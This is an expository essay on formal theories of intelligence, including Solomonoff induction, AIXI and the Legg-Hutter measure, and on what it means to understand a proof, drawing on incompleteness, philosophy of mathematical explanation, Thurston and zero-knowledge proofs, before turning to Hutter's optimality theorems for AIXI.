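# Whether humans can understand correct results that formal theories of intelligence produce

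## Formal theories of intelligence and the results they yield

A formal theory of intelligence is a mathematical definition of agents, predictors or goals, together with the theorems that follow from it. The best-known example centres on AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI cannot run on any computer, but mathematicians can still prove theorems about it. Researchers use such theories to ask what the most capable possible learner would be like, what no learner could do, and what any successful agent must contain.

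A theorem in one of these theories can be correct without anyone understanding it. A person or a program can confirm that every step of the proof obeys the rules, even if nobody can explain why the theorem holds or whether it has anything to do with brains or existing AI systems. The problem has lately become practical, because AI can produce mathematics faster than people can read it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, mentions AI runs that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check.

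### Axioms, derivations and interpretation

A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and rules for writing new statements from old ones. A derivation is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. The last statement is a theorem.

Suppose a formal system has two axioms, A(a, b) and A(b, c), and one rule, that anyone who has written A(x, y) and A(y, z) may write A(x, z). Then A(a, c) is a theorem with a three-line derivation. The axioms and the rule do not specify what the letters mean. If A means "is a biological ancestor of" and a, b and c are Ann, her son Ben and his daughter Cleo, the theorem is that Ann is an ancestor of Cleo. If A means "is greater than" and the letters are 3, 2 and 1, the same three lines prove that 3 is greater than 1. An interpretation is this link between the symbols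 and what they are supposed to be about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* has a similar example: logicians can translate a simple theory of ancestors into arithmetic, but the translation does not turn ancestors into numbers.

Suppose Ben turns out to be adopted. The derivation is still valid, but one of its axioms is false of the real family, so it no longer supports the conclusion about Ann and Cleo. Theories of intelligence carry the same risk. Their symbols have names like "agent" and "reward", but the proofs would be equally valid if the names were "blob" and "number".

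A fixed procedure can check a derivation by recognising the axioms and the correct uses of the rules. Finding out whether a statement has a derivation at all is much harder. In *Gödel's Proof*, Suber warns against confusing these tasks, because a well-made system of arithmetic has an effective test for whether something is a proof but usually has none for whether a statement is a theorem.

### Turing machines and Kolmogorov complexity

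In 1936, the mathematician Alan Turing gave the word "mechanical" an exact meaning. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, following a finite table of instructions. De Mol (2018) explains in *Turing Machines* that these machines are intended to help people investigate what can and cannot be computed. A universal Turing machine reads a description of any other machine from its tape and imitates it. That description is a program, and an ordinary laptop is a universal machine apart from its limited memory.

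Turing argued that his machines can calculate everything anyone could calculate by a fixed, step-by-step procedure. Tamburrini (1998) points out in *Turing machines* that if Turing was right, a proof that no Turing machine can do some task establishes an absolute limit on anything that computes.

The most famous of these limits concerns the halting problem. No program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. The short argument for this goes back to Turing's paper. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of a program p, uses H to find out whether p stops when run on its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, H's output about D is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

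Programs also give a way to measure how much structure an object has. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $p$ is a program written in zeros and ones, $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits, and $U(p) = x$ means that the universal machine $U$ outputs $x$ when it runs $p$. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, contrast two strings. The first is a trillion zeros, which a short program with a loop can print, so its complexity is tiny. The second is a long irregular string that begins 111010110000010 and probably has no program much shorter than itself. Most strings are like the second, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

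The choice of universal machine changes the value of $K$ by at most a constant. A program for one machine runs on another with an interpreter in front of it, so switching machines adds at most the interpreter's length, whatever the string. No program can compute $K$, which is a worse drawback. Finding the shortest program for a string would require running all the shorter candidates, some of which never stop, and no general method can identify those because the halting problem is undecidable. In practice, people approximate $K$ with tools such as file compressors.

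### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a theory of prediction. His idea was to keep every hypothesis that fits the data and to trust the simpler ones more. The hypotheses are programs, and the probability that Solomonoff induction gives in advance to data beginning with $x$ is

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum runs over all programs whose output starts with $x$ (the asterisk stands for whatever comes afterwards). Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, the chance of writing it by flipping a fair coin for every bit, which is about one in a thousand for a 10-bit program and one in a million for a 20-bit one. The predicted probability that a given symbol comes next is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs whose output continues with that symbol.

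Legg and Hutter illustrate the preference for simplicity with an ordinary intelligence-test question. Asked what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, but it gives 58 for the fifth. Solomonoff induction keeps both rules but gives far more weight to the rule $2k$ because its program is shorter.

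*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) recounts the main theorem about the method, which is that its predictions converge rapidly to the true probabilities if the data come from any computable probability distribution. This happens because $M$ can be rewritten as a weighted average of all computable distributions, so the true one starts with a weight above zero. Whenever the mixture predicts worse than the true distribution, the true distribution tends to gain weight relative to the others. Its weight cannot exceed one, so the mixture's total shortfall is bounded, and the bound is higher when the source of the data is more complex.

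Someone might still wonder why the method uses these weights and no others. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) derives the method from four general principles, given background assumptions that include a particular universal machine and a penalty for wrong predictions. A sceptic can still dispute the principles.

### AIXI and the Legg-Hutter measure

An observer only needs to predict, but an agent also affects what happens next. In each cycle $k$ of Hutter's set-up, the agent sends an action $a_k$, and the environment then sends back an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins fell, and the reward is one dollar or nothing. With fair coins the best guess is always one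 head, but a player who notices that the coins are biased should change strategy.

AIXI first needs a weight for every history $h$, a complete record of actions, observations and rewards from the first cycle to the last, which is cycle $m$:

$$W(h) = \sum_{q \text{ fits } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each $q$ is a program that could be the environment: fed the agent's actions, it outputs observations and rewards. Programs that disagree with what has already happened drop out, and the rest get Solomonoff's weights. In cycle $k$ AIXI then chooses as follows, where $e_k$ is short for the observation and reward of that cycle taken together:

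$$\text{next action} = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} R(h)\, W(h)$$

$R(h)$ is the total reward in the history from now until the last cycle. The alternating sums and maxima go through the possible futures in order, averaging when the environment moves and picking the best option when the agent moves. The symbol "arg max" means that AIXI takes the action that makes the whole expression largest. Hutter fits all of this into one line, and remarks that nobody should expect to "grasp the full meaning and power" of the theory from it.

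For example, suppose one cycle remains and only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Under the shorter program, pressing left gives a reward of 1 and pressing right gives 0. Under the longer program, these rewards are reversed. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, and AIXI presses left. If the longer program gave a reward of 5 for pressing right, the expected reward for right would be 1, and AIXI would press right even though the longer program is less likely.

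AIXI is uncomputable. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) traces this to the halting problem, since no method can determine which programs will halt on the universal machine. Some algorithms come closer to AIXI the longer they run, but Genewein and colleagues call them impractical because brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of computation to keep improving steadily.

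Legg and Hutter then used the same ingredients to score agents. They collected definitions of intelligence, many of them from psychologists, and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula puts that sentence into symbols:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ stands for the agent and $\mu$ for an environment. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$, and $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is that environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity. The sum $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's universal intelligence.

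Some of the resulting scores look odd at first. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, scores very low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward ranks above it. AIXI has the highest score of all. The ranking also depends somewhat on the choice of universal machine, as Legg and Hutter concede. A ten-bit difference in complexity changes an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

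Every agent has a value of $\Upsilon$ by definition, but the claim that this value measures intelligence is an interpretation, which no derivation can establish. Legg and Hutter support it in the only way possible, by arguing that their informal definition of intelligence is reasonable and that each symbol adequately represents a part of it.

### What kinds of theorem come out

Solomonoff's convergence theorem and AIXI's top score are optimality results. Each shows that no rival does better than a particular ideal predictor or agent by some measure. Researchers dispute the value of the measure used for AIXI.

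The halting problem is the model for many impossibility results. Legg (2018) proved one in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, showing that powerful computable predictors must be complex.

Other theorems assume that an agent does well across some range of tasks and conclude that it must have some internal structure, such as a model of its surroundings. These come closest to being claims about real minds, because they do not assume an agent that nobody could build. They also require the most interpretation, because their meaning depends on what the mathematics counts as a model.

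### Incompleteness

A formal system is consistent if it never derives both a statement and its negation, and complete if it always derives one or the other. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem, which J. Barkley Rosser later improved. In its improved form, the theorem is that any consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic is incomplete, meaning that it can neither prove nor refute some statements in its language.

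Gödel gave every formula and every derivation a code number, so that "this is a proof of that" becomes a relation between numbers. For a system F, he could then construct an arithmetical sentence G that F proves equivalent to "no number codes a proof of G in F". If F proved G, it would also prove that such a proof exists, and therefore prove the negation of G, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true because it is equivalent to the statement that F has no proof of G.

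The halting problem gives a similar result in a form better suited to questions about programs. Suppose that F can express statements of the form "program p never halts" and proves nothing false about halting. If F settled the question for every program, a computer could determine whether any program halts by listing F's proofs until the answer appeared. That would solve the halting problem, which no computer can do. So for some p, F proves neither answer. This p never halts, because if it did, a record of its run would be a proof that it does. "Program p never halts" is then a true statement that F cannot prove.

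Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is about what can be derived in a particular formal system. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it does not show that some truths are absolutely unprovable, though people often read it that way. If G is a true sentence that a system F cannot prove, anyone can add G to F as a new axiom. The larger system then proves G in one line, but it has an unprovable sentence of its own. The limit is still serious, because some arithmetical truths cannot be proved even from the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for all ordinary mathematics. Proving them would take methods that mathematicians do not now regard as unproblematic. Gödel's second theorem adds that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Some weaker systems are complete, such as Euclidean geometry in its usual logical form, where a mechanical procedure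 decides every question.

Gödel's incompleteness result concerns statements that have no derivation. It does not by itself explain why people find some theorems incomprehensible, because theorems have derivations.

### Four questions about a result

To evaluate the claim that AIXI is the optimal agent, for example, a reader needs to know whether the derivation is valid, what the claim means, why it is true, and what it implies about actual minds. A reader can know some of these things without knowing the others.

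Validity is the only one of these that can be checked just by following rules. A program called a proof assistant can check a proof written out in full detail without anyone reading it.

The statement is harder to interpret because "optimal" can mean several different things. In *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction*, it means that no other agent does better than AIXI in all possible environments. This is a weak property, since any agent that is unbeatable in at least one environment also has it. For Genewein and colleagues, it means that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights, though other agents can still beat AIXI in particular environments. In 2009, Hutter thought that a convincing notion of optimality was still missing.

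AIXI has the top score on the Legg-Hutter measure because it picks the actions with the greatest expected reward under a certain weighting of environments, and the measure adds up expected rewards under the same kind of weighting. Legg and Hutter say this is no coincidence, since they developed the measure from an earlier ranking that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. A reader who knows this understands the theorem better than one who has checked every line of its proof without noticing the connection.

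The hardest of these questions is what the theorem shows about actual minds. AIXI has unlimited time and memory, unlike any brain or existing AI system. It can represent only computable environments and is not itself computable, so it cannot represent a world that contains itself. Genewein and colleagues see some support in the theory for the way companies now train large models, though they call the argument neither complete nor conclusive. They compare the theory's practical use to that of thermodynamics for someone who wants to build an engine. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a human would score, and thought some machine learning algorithms might do better.

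## What it takes to understand a theorem

A person understands a theorem if they can say what it means, why it holds, and what changes if its assumptions change. Knowing that it is true takes much less. Most people who know Pythagoras's theorem learned it from a teacher, and they know it is true even if they cannot prove it.

If mathematicians only wanted to know which statements are true, they would have little use for a second proof of anything. In fact they keep finding new proofs of old theorems. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, takes an example from the Greek mathematician Diophantus. The numbers 5 and 13 are both sums of two squares, since 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and so is their product, since 65 = 7² + 4². The same goes for any two numbers of this kind, and school algebra is enough to prove it:

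$$(a^2+b^2)(c^2+d^2) = (ac-bd)^2 + (ad+bc)^2$$

The identity $(a^2+b^2)(c^2+d^2)=(ac-bd)^2+(ad+bc)^2$ shows that the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares. Anyone can check it by multiplying out both sides, but the terms seem to fit together by luck. Another proof shows why they fit. It uses the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is a square root of −1. Multiplying such a number by its mirror image $a-bi$ gives $a^2+b^2$, its "norm". Arithmetic works the same way if $i$ and $-i$ trade places, so the mirror image of a product is the product of the mirror images, and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Sums of two squares are exactly the norms of Gaussian integers, so the product of two such sums is another.

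Checking every step of a proof does not guarantee understanding either. In 1990 Don Zagier published a one-sentence proof that every prime one more than a multiple of 4 is a sum of two squares. For such a prime $p$, he considers the solutions of $x^2+4yz=p$ in positive whole numbers. A strange three-part formula pairs the solutions off and leaves exactly one without a partner, so the number of solutions is odd. Swapping $y$ and $z$ also pairs solutions off, but an odd number of solutions cannot all have partners, so some solution has $y=z$, which makes $p$ equal to $x^2+(2y)^2$. For $p=13$, the solutions $(x,y,z)$ are $(1,1,3)$, $(1,3,1)$ and $(3,1,1)$. Swapping turns $(1,1,3)$ into $(1,3,1)$ and leaves $(3,1,1)$ unchanged, so $13=3^2+2^2$.

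According to *Beyond World Models* (2025), many mathematicians can easily verify Zagier's proof but struggle to understand it. The three-part formula works, but the proof doesn't explain where it came from. Henri Poincaré described the same dissatisfaction in 1908, in a passage that Avigad quotes. He thought most people want to know why the steps of a proof "are linked together in one order rather than in another".

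### Two proofs about odd numbers

The first $n$ odd numbers always add up to $n^2$. For example, 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. In *Explanation in Mathematics*, D'Alessandro compares two proofs of this theorem.

One proof that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$ is by induction, which means showing that a claim holds for 1 and that whenever it holds for some number it also holds for the next. The claim holds for 1 because $1 = 1^2$. Now suppose it holds for $n$. The next odd number is $2n+1$, so the new total is $n^2+2n+1$, which equals $(n+1)^2$. The claim therefore holds for 2, hence for 3, and so on forever.

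The other proof uses nested squares of dots. Start with one dot. Three more dots, placed around it in an L, make a 2-by-2 square. Five more in a larger L make a 3-by-3 square, and seven more make a 4-by-4 square. In this grid each dot has become a number, which shows the L it belongs to:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

Enlarging an $n$-by-$n$ square of dots to the next size takes $n$ dots along one side, $n$ along the other and one for the corner. That makes $2n+1$, the next odd number.

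D'Alessandro thinks the induction gives no clue why odd numbers should have anything to do with squares, whereas the dots make it easy to see. This is a little puzzling, because both proofs rely on the same arithmetic. In the picture, $n^2+2n+1$ is a square of dots plus the L added around it. Sangwin and Tanswell (2023), in *Developing new picture proofs that the sums of the first n odd integers are squares*, ask when two proofs of this same theorem count as different.

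Still, someone playing with dots could discover the formula $n^2$, while the induction can only confirm it for someone who already has it. The grid also shows why the formula holds for every $n$ at once. The L numbered $k$ consists of the first $k$ dots in row $k$ and the first $k$ in column $k$, with the corner counted once, which makes $2k-1$ dots. So a square of any size splits into consecutive odd numbers starting from 1, and no case has to be proved before another.

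A reader of the dot proof can also change the problem. Suppose the starting shape is a 1-by-2 rectangle instead of a single dot. Adding Ls of 4, 6 and 8 dots then makes 2-by-3, 3-by-4 and 4-by-5 rectangles, so the first $n$ even numbers add up to $n(n+1)$. Induction would prove that formula just as easily, but somebody would have to guess it first.

### Proofs that explain

Philosophers have tried to find a general difference between proofs that explain a theorem and proofs that only establish it. In 1978 Mark Steiner proposed that an explanatory proof depends visibly on a "characterizing property", a feature that distinguishes an object from others in its family. If we replace the object with another from the family, the theorem should fail or become a different theorem. In the definition that Gijsbers quotes, readers should see "as we vary the object how the theorem changes in response".

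Steiner's best illustration is a proof of Pythagoras's theorem, which he described in a mailing-list message, *Sum of the first n positive integers* (Steiner, 1999). A line from the right angle of a triangle, perpendicular to the longest side, cuts the triangle into two smaller ones of the same shape. The longest sides of the small triangles are the two shorter sides of the original, and the two small areas add up to the large one. The areas of figures with the same shape are proportional to the squares of their matching sides, so the squares on the two shorter sides add up to the square on the longest. If the angle is not a right angle, two smaller triangles of the original shape no longer fill the original exactly. Working out the discrepancy gives the law of cosines, which covers all triangles.

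Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu raised the most damaging objection to Steiner's account when they found a proof in real analysis that mathematicians regard as explanatory but that does not fit his definition. Michael Resnik and David Kushner also argued that whether a proof explains depends on the context. D'Alessandro reports that philosophers now generally consider the account unpromising. But even if Steiner was wrong about what explanation is, being able to turn Pythagoras's theorem into the law of cosines is a good sign that someone understands Pythagoras's theorem.

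Philip Kitcher looked at whole bodies of knowledge instead of single proofs. On his view, people understand more when they can derive many conclusions from a few patterns of argument, provided the patterns are strict enough that they don't fit just anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) describes a test of this view using real closed fields, which are number systems that share the basic algebraic laws of the real numbers. Mathematicians can prove a theorem for the real numbers and then use a "transfer" result to extend it to all these systems. Gregory Brumfiel refused to do this in a 1979 book because he thought such proofs establish a theorem for all the systems but explain it only for the real numbers. When Hafner and Mancosu applied Kitcher's model to three methods of proof in this area, its rankings contradicted the judgement of mathematicians.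 A defender of Kitcher could reply that the mathematicians are mistaken, but then the model no longer describes what mathematicians want from an explanation.

Marc Lange's best-known contribution is his argument in *Why proofs by mathematical induction are generally not explanatory* (Lange, 2009). It can be illustrated with the theorem that the first n odd numbers add up to n². An ordinary induction starts at n = 1 and goes up. But a proof can also start at n = 5, where 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 + 9 = 25, and go up by adding the next odd number and down by subtracting the last one. If the ordinary proof explains the theorem, then the case of 1 helps explain the case of 5, and if the proof from 5 explains it, then the case of 5 helps explain the case of 1. Explanations cannot run in a circle, so the two proofs cannot both explain the theorem. Lange sees no difference between them except where they start,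 so he concludes that neither does.

Critics have attacked several steps of Lange's argument. Alan Baker denies that the proofs explain equally well, since the one from 5 has to go both up and down and may explain less for that reason. Miguel Hoeltje and colleagues deny that a general truth explains its instances, which Lange needs to get from "every number" to 5. Baker's objection seems stronger, because a proof that needs an extra part isn't obviously as good as one that doesn't. Lange's argument also applies to the picture of dots unless the reader takes in the whole grid at once, because someone could start from a 5-by-5 square, adding Ls to make it bigger and removing them to make it smaller.

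In *Aspects of Mathematical Explanation* (2014), Lange argues that when a theorem has a striking feature, such as a symmetry, an explanatory proof derives that feature from a similar one in the problem. For example, if a polynomial equation has only real coefficients, its non-real solutions come in pairs, $a+bi$ and $a-bi$. Algebraic manipulation can prove this, but for Lange the reason is that the laws of complex arithmetic stay the same when $i$ and $-i$ are swapped. Otávio Bueno and a co-author object that it is unclear why this counts as a symmetry. Lange himself doubts that all explanatory proofs follow a single pattern.

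Explanations may not have to be proofs. *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof* uses the term "proof chauvinism" for the assumption that they must be, and argues that this assumption gets Galois theory wrong. Galois theory is the branch of algebra that explains when a polynomial equation has a formula for its solutions. If this argument is right, a reader could follow the best available proof of a theorem and still need the surrounding theory to understand the theorem.

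### Abilities and feelings

Avigad thinks that understanding mathematics consists of a person's abilities to reason about it. Someone who understands the concept of a group, a basic structure in algebra, can define it, recognise examples, tell different kinds of groups apart and apply theorems about groups. Someone who understands a proof can justify its steps, and can also find that proof or others like it. *Understanding in mathematics* (2024) makes the related proposal that understanding a proof means rationally reconstructing the plan behind it.

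One objection is that abilities are only symptoms of understanding. A pupil can learn to do long division perfectly without any idea of why it works, and researchers in mathematics education therefore distinguish "procedural" from "conceptual" knowledge. Avigad answers that a sufficiently detailed description of someone's abilities, including which depend on which others, can explain performance as well as record it. The pupil who only knows the routine will get stuck when the problem changes, so she lacks an ability that a better student has.

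Avigad deliberately leaves open who or what has the abilities, so a program or a whole community of mathematicians could understand a theorem that no single person does. Some people will consider this a drawback, though others will not. On this account, whether humans understand a result depends on which of the relevant abilities people have.

A more radical objection is that understanding is only a feeling. Avigad admits that the Gaussian-integer proof gives even experts a warm glow. Philosophers judging which proofs explain often just report opposite intuitions. Lange quotes James Robert Brown, who finds the induction about odd numbers more explanatory than the picture, and Gila Hanna, who thinks that inductions in general do not explain. If trained people can disagree so flatly, perhaps "now I understand" describes only a pleasant mental state.

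People can be wrong about whether they understand. A student may feel sure that she understands complex analysis and then fail every exercise. Avigad points out that if we ask a teacher what it means for her to understand the subject, the teacher will list the problems she can solve and the theorems she can apply, without mentioning how she feels. The dispute about induction could be made more concrete in the same way. Lange cites a few studies suggesting that students generally find inductive proofs poor at explaining, but those studies report students' opinions. It would be more informative to give some students the proof by induction and others the proof with dots, then see which group is better at working out the sum of the even numbers.

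Some abilities may also come from computation. In *Varieties of mathematical understanding*, Avigad (2023) contrasts the conceptual understanding mathematicians traditionally want with the kinds of understanding they get from computer-heavy results in geometry. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) accepts that formal proofs may sometimes provide a distinct kind of understanding, but denies that formal correctness is therefore enough to make a proof valuable.

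### Thurston on human understanding

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston argued that mathematicians' job is to help people understand and think about mathematics, and that theorems are only part of that. He thought that even the controversy over the computer proof of the four-colour theorem arose because people wanted to understand the proof, and had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

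Thurston used the derivative to show how varied understanding can be. He listed seven ways of thinking about it, including as the slope of a curve, as an instantaneous speed, and as what someone sees when looking at a graph under stronger and stronger microscopes. He remembered having to work to absorb each one and reconcile it with the others. The differences between them begin to disappear when someone translates them into precise formal definitions.

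Thurston's own career supplied a more worrying example. As a young man he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He wrote them up in a formidable style that assumed a lot of background. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field, and mathematicians were advising one another to stay out of it because he was "cleaning it out". He did not think the field had run out of good questions. By 1994 he believed that few mathematicians understood it nearly as well as experts had when he was working on it. If he was right, understanding of the field had shrunk even though the theorems were still in print and still correct.

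When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he tried to communicate his way of thinking as well as his results, and sent notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of his main proof to topologists in two minutes, but analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow. For other parts, the reverse was true. The difficulty of understanding a proof therefore depends a lot on what its readers already know.

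This account is Thurston's own recollection, and he had a stake in the argument. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often forget that his essay was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and complained that Thurston had never fully published one of his great results. In their answer to him, *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they objected that understanding comes on many levels and that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should not generalise from his own case. That is a good reason to doubt that informal insight would serve everyone as well as it served Thurston, but it does much less to weaken his claim about what mathematics is for. That claim is incomplete, however, because Thurston never defines understanding and admits that his description of mathematics sounds almost circular. The abilities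 Avigad describes are one way to supply the missing definition.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

In the 1980s Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a claim is true but reveals nothing else, so the verifier gains no insight into why it is true. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson then devised one for graph colouring.

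A graph here is a set of points with lines, or edges, between some of them. A three-colouring gives each point one of three colours so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. For a large graph, finding one can be extremely hard. Suppose that the prover has a three-colouring and wants to convince the verifier that it exists without showing it to her. They repeat the following round many times:

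1. The prover shuffles the colours at random, so that, for example, all the red points become blue, the blue ones green and the green ones red.
2. He writes each point's new colour on a slip of paper and locks it in a box with that point's name on it.
3. The verifier picks one edge at random.
4. The prover unlocks the two boxes at its ends. If the colours match, or either slip has no proper colour on it, the verifier rejects the claim. Otherwise they start again with a fresh shuffle.

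If no three-colouring exists, then whatever the prover puts in the boxes, at least one edge must be bad. In a graph with 100 edges the verifier has at least a 1 in 100 chance of picking a bad edge, so a cheating prover survives each round with a probability of at most 0.99. Since she picks afresh every time, the chance that he survives 1,000 rounds is at most

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

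A false claim has at most about a 37% chance of passing 100 rounds, and less than a 1% chance of passing 500. This differs from the chance that a claim is false once it has passed, which also depends on how plausible the claim was to begin with.

The shuffle prevents the verifier from learning anything about the colouring. In each round she sees two different colours in random order, which she could have produced herself by drawing two colours out of a hat. She can't combine what she sees in different rounds, because the red of one round may be the blue of the next. Computers use encryption instead of the boxes, so in practice the guarantee also depends on the encryption being hard to break.

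The method extends to ordinary theorems. A computer can translate a statement into a graph that has a three-colouring exactly when the statement has a derivation of at most a million lines. Anyone who has the derivation can work out the colouring. The graph would be enormous, and reaching the same level of confidence would take about ten rounds for every edge, but in principle a prover could convince others that a famous conjecture has a proof without revealing any of the ideas in it.

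The verifier would then have excellent evidence that the theorem is true. She could use it in her own work and, because she understands the protocol, explain why she believes it, but she could not explain why the theorem holds. More evidence would not help. With the 100-edge graph, 10,000 rounds would bring the chance of a successful fraud below one in $10^{43}$, but she would understand the colouring no better than after the first round. So understanding cannot simply be very well-supported knowledge. It also can't be just any ability that comes from learning a theorem, because the verifier gains the ability to rely on it.

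### Four tests of understanding

The abilities that the verifier lacks are fairly easy to test for. The easiest test is to ask her to restate the result in other words, and she might well pass it, because she has to know what the claim is before anyone can convince her of it. Repeating it word for word shouldn't count. Someone who can restate the theorem about odd numbers should be able to say straight away that the first thousand add up to a million. Restating a theorem about agents includes saying what words like "optimal" or "model" stand for in the mathematics.

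A harder test is to state the main idea of the proof. For the sum of odd numbers, the idea is that each odd number forms the L-shaped border that turns one square into the next. *Beyond World Models* uses a similar test, taken from Avigad's earlier work, and describes the idea of Zagier's proof as counting the same set in two ways. People can check every line of Zagier's proof and still not come up with that summary.

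Another test of understanding is to ask what happens if an assumption changes. A reader who understands Steiner's proof of Pythagoras's theorem can tell what goes wrong when the angle is no longer a right angle. Lange and Atoosa Kasirzadeh both deny that answering what-if questions goes together with explanatory power in mathematics. They criticize a theory of explanation that requires people to imagine that mathematical truths are false, for example that 13 is not prime. This test doesn't require that, because triangles without a right angle are possible. But a person could pass it by remembering the law of cosines from school, so it works best with changes she has not seen before.

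The most demanding test of understanding is to use the method on a new problem. Someone who has understood how the dots form squares might try building cubes instead. Enlarging a cube from side $n$ to side $n+1$ adds a shell of $3n^2+3n+1$ unit cubes, so the first four shells, starting from $n=0$, contain 1, 7, 19 and 37 unit cubes, and the running totals are 1, 8, 27 and 64.

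## What the optimality theorems for AIXI show

Much of the case for calling AIXI optimal rests on theorems that Hutter proved in the early 2000s. The theorems are correct, and some of their proofs are only a few lines long. In 2015, however, Hutter and Jan Leike showed that one of them is true of every possible agent, no matter how badly it performs. They also pointed out that another does not apply to AIXI in the setting Hutter designed it for.

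### Hutter's theorems

A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does after every possible history. Its value in an environment is the agent's expected reward there, on a scale from 0 (no reward ever) to 1 (full reward in every cycle). AIXI is the policy with the highest average value over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily.

Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that agents like AIXI are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. By definition, AIXI has the highest weighted average value across environments. Suppose there were only two environments, with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and AIXI had values of 0.6 and 0.3 in them. Its average would be 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54. A rival with values of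 0.6 and 0.4 would have a higher average, 0.56, so no such rival can exist. The same argument works for infinitely many environments, as long as each has a weight above zero.

Hutter regarded Pareto optimality as only a "necessary condition" for an optimal agent, so he also proved a stricter version, balanced Pareto optimality. Another agent may beat AIXI in some environments, but its weighted losses elsewhere must be at least as large as its weighted gains. In the example, an agent that gained 0.1 over AIXI in the second environment would lose at least 0.025 in the first.

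Hutter's other main result is about learning. A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if, in each of them, its average reward approaches what an agent could get if it knew the environment from the start. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimizing for a class, then the policy with the highest weighted average reward over that class is self-optimizing too.

Suppose some learner comes within 0.001 of the best possible value in every environment. Its weighted average shortfall is at most 0.001, so the shortfall of the policy with the highest weighted average value is also at most 0.001 on average. If the true environment has a weight of 0.01, that policy's shortfall there is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1, because a larger shortfall would push its average above 0.001 even if it were perfect everywhere else. As the learner has more time to learn, its shortfall approaches zero,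 and so does this bound on the policy's shortfall in the true environment.

The theorem applies only if some policy is self-optimizing for the class of environments, and some classes have no such policy. For example, a class might contain two environments in which each press of a left button gives a reward of 0.5 until the right button is pressed. Pressing the right button even once brings full reward forever in the first environment and ends all reward forever in the second. An agent that never presses right falls short in the first environment, and an agent that tries it falls short in the second, so no policy is self-optimizing for a class that contains both. The class of all computable environments contains both, so the theorem gives AIXI no guarantee there. The theorem does apply to narrower classes, such as ergodic Markov decision processes. In these, what happens next depends only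 on the current state and action, and some policy keeps returning to every state, so a mistake need not be permanent.

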